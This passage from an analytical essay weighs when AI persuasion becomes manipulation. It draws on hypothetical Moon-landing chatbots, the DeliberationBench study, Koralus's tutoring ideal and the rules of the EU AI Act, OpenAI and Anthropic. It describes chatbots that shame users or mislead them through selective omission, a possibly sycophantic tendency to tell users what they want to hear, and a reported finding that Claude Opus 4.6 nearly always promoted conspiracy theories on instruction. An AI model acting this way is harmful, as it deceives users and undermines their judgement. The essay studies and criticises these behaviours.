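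Leaving the figure out would prevent this mistake, but including it with the two sentences that explain it would also prepare the reader to meet it elsewhere. Lack of space may force a headline writer to omit things, but a chatbot usually has plenty of room, so its operator needs a better reason for hiding a fact that the person would want to know.

### Can a nudge be a reason?

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan automatically but let them opt out. Critics say nudges work by bypassing reason, since many people stay in the plan without thinking about it. Kong similarly associates manipulation with fast, automatic thinking and rational persuasion with slow, deliberate thinking.

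The philosopher Neil Levy disagrees. In "Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink" (2019), he argues that many nudges give people real reasons. Automatically enrolling employees in a pension plan implies that the employer recommends it. Someone who knows little about pensions and follows that recommendation is responding sensibly to evidence, even if they do it quickly and couldn't say why. Levy has made a similar point about inviting people to speak, in a passage Aird quotes. An invitation signals that the hosts consider the speaker worth hearing, so it affects how much the audience should believe what the speaker says.

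If Levy is right, quick reactions can also be reasonable in the Moon-landing case. A chatbot might mention that the Soviet Union, which had strong reason to expose a hoax, never disputed the landings. The person may be impressed at once, without working through the argument, but they are still reacting to good evidence.

Levy's argument doesn't justify the chatbot's use of shame. An employer who recommends a plan has presumably considered whether it is a good one, so the recommendation is some evidence that it is. But telling someone that their children are embarrassed by them would work about as well against a true belief as a false one, so the person learns nothing about the Moon from it.

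Whether the selective chatbot is legitimate depends on why its operator left something out. When a knowledgeable speaker presents a case, the listener can usually assume that nothing important is missing. That assumption is correct if the operator omitted the lost tapes because they hardly matter. But if the operator omitted them because this listener would have thought they mattered, the listener is falsely assured that nothing important is missing, even though every stated fact is true. Misleading people with true statements can therefore wrong them even when the conclusion is correct.

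Levy's reply shows that a person can respond rationally to a nudge, but it leaves open whether they were owed more than a nudge. A patient may be wise to rely on a surgeon's tone of voice and still be entitled to hear the risks before signing the consent form.

### Comparing AI with a fair process

These accounts depend on what a persuader intended and what went on in the listener's mind, both of which are hard to observe in millions of conversations. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require observing either. It compares how chatbots change opinions with how opinions change in deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s.

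In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens gives opinions on some policies, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the policies in small groups, and questions experts who disagree. The organisers then ask the citizens for their opinions again. People who disagree about the policies may still agree that this process is a fair way to change someone's mind, so a test based on the process doesn't need to assume which policies are right.

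Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including voting, taxes, energy and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of six LLMs. Three-quarters were to discuss proposals with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The researchers set the models up as discussion partners and did not tell them to persuade anyone.

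About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in these conversations. The conversations about travel showed no such pattern, so the match came from discussing the policies and not merely from using a chatbot. The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some much more than others.

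Unlike the polls, the conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinions, a measure of their spread, had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. After the conversations, it rose by 0.11 for the proposals on general politics and by 0.10 for those on AI. The rise was not clearly larger than in the group that talked about travel, so discussing the proposals may not have caused it. The polls had also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, whereas the conversations left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than political opponents do, but did not test this.

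They also warn that matching outcomes can come from different mechanisms, and they advise developers not to train models to score well on the test. The shaming chatbot, for example, would match the polls very well if it bullied every participant towards the opinion that the polls had produced. People who join a deliberative poll have also agreed to reconsider their views and can question experts from both sides, and a chatbot can arrive at the same average opinion without either being true of its users.

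The benchmark is more useful for spotting models that need investigation. If a model kept moving people's views in the opposite direction from deliberation, someone should find out why, especially if the change would benefit the company that made it. The model might still be right. Hewitt and colleagues accept that an LLM could supply information the poll lacked, and that the people who chose the briefing materials could not be perfectly neutral.

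### An AI that asks instead of steering

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) starts from the dilemma that life is becoming too complicated for people to manage every decision without AI, but an AI that simplifies their decisions may end up making them. Koralus argues that nudging becomes much more dangerous when an AI can do it in every part of life and adjust it to each person. People in a city who all see the same warning label can argue about whether it belongs there, but if each of them receives a different nudge in private, they have nothing in common to object to. The selective chatbot raises the same problem, since each believer would hear a different selection of facts.

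Defenders of nudging reply that some influence is unavoidable, because somebody has to decide what people see first. A chatbot must also mention one fact before another. Koralus accepts that people need defaults but denies that this makes all influence alike. A street that developed gradually and one designed to lead people past a particular shop both affect where people walk, but only the second was meant to steer them.

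Koralus argues that people remain autonomous when they own their judgements, and that they can own a judgement even if somebody else prompted it. Suppose someone thinks that knowledge is just true belief with a good justification. A friend asks whether a person knows the time if they read it correctly from a watch that, unknown to them, has stopped. Most people who are asked this decide that the person doesn't know the time, and revise their definition. They own the new judgement because they answered the friend's question for themselves.

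Koralus calls the aim "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would stick to it however they took up the relevant further questions. In Koralus's example, a hurried customer would normally order fish and vegetables, and would choose the same after careful thought. A large banner showing the most popular dish makes them afraid of missing out, so they order that instead. They wouldn't have done so if they had stopped to ask whether they cared about popularity.

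The person who gave in to the shaming chatbot is in a similar position, because they could lose the new belief just by asking what their children's embarrassment has to do with whether the landings happened. The selective chatbot is harder to judge by this standard. The landings did happen and the lost tapes have an innocent explanation, so the new belief might survive every further question. But Koralus also requires whoever raises the questions to be trying to help the person reach a judgement that would survive them, and the selective chatbot's operator was trying to keep a question from coming up.

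Koralus proposes a good philosophy tutor as a model for AI. The tutor makes sure that students face the important questions and don't just repeat a view, but doesn't try to convert them. Students may not know what the tutor thinks, and can end up with a different opinion. The AI would also need to be controlled by its users and have strong privacy, so that people could think freely with it.

Koralus cites the 2024 debunking experiments as an early sign that this is possible. Those chatbots were instructed to persuade people, and a tutor would not be. But when Costello and colleagues later told a version of the chatbot only to inform people, it worked about as well, so an operator might be able to drop the aim of persuading and still correct as many people.

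The proposal has two weak points. First, someone has to decide which questions are relevant, and Koralus would leave much of this to communities that users choose to join. The Moon-landing believer could choose a community of hoax theorists who ask only about shadows and flags. Second, the AI would sometimes have to steer the inquiry a little, as tutors do. Koralus wants it to seek the truth itself, which should help with the first problem, but to do so it would have to raise questions that the user's community ignores.

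Questioning also takes time, and a patient about to choose ginger over chemotherapy may not have enough. Telling them plainly that ginger does not cure cancer, and giving the evidence, is compatible with respecting their judgement, because they can still ask questions and refuse.

### What the current rules allow

The European Union's AI Act includes a ban on manipulative AI in Article 5. Kong quotes the main provision, which covers an AI system only if all of the following are true:

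- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- It aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

None of the three Moon-landing chatbots would break this rule. Even the shaming one changes only a belief about 1969, which leads to no harmful decision. If a similar chatbot shamed a parent into vaccinating a child, it might well impair the parent's ability to decide, but significant harm would be unlikely. Article 5 protects people's ability to decide only where impairing it is likely to cause significant harm, so it permits most persuasion towards the truth that doesn't engage people's reasoning, though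 other laws may restrict it.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is stricter in this respect. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised it around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

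Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its judgement for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out consequences and help a user reflect, for instance before they send an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. By the same reasoning, even if a model correctly predicts that someone who denies the Moon landings would accept them after enough thought, it should not try to bypass that thought.

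OpenAI also promises, as a fixed principle in its *Model Spec* (2025), not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version left such principles unchanged. The principle has no exception for true conclusions, so it should rule out the shaming chatbot if open shaming counts as manipulation. The selective chatbot is more likely to be allowed, because although models should approach questions objectively by default, a developer can explicitly ask for a particular perspective.

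Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with the Model Spec's rules and principles, but the constitution is more specific about persuasion. Under it, Claude should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. This excludes the shaming chatbot even if its conclusion is true.

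The constitution also tells Claude not to create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. It allows Claude to write a one-sided essay on request, because the person who asked knows what they are getting. The Moon-landing believer did not ask for one, so the selective chatbot would break the rule if its omissions led them to think NASA's records were complete.

| Rules | Open chatbot allowed? | Selective chatbot allowed? | Shaming chatbot allowed? |
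|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, unless significant harm is likely | Yes, unless significant harm is likely |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Yes | Not by default, but a developer can ask for one side | No, if open shaming counts as manipulation |
| Anthropic's constitution | Yes | No, if the omissions create a false impression | No |

The companies' documents describe goals that their models don't always meet, as OpenAI acknowledges about its own models. Anthropic's constitution forbids deception, yet when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to promote conspiracy theories, it nearly always did.

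Users also can't easily tell which kind of chatbot they are using. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI committed to being open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encouraged outside developers to do the same but did not require them to. Someone using a debunking app built on such a model may therefore never learn whether the developer told it to give all the relevant facts or only the persuasive ones.
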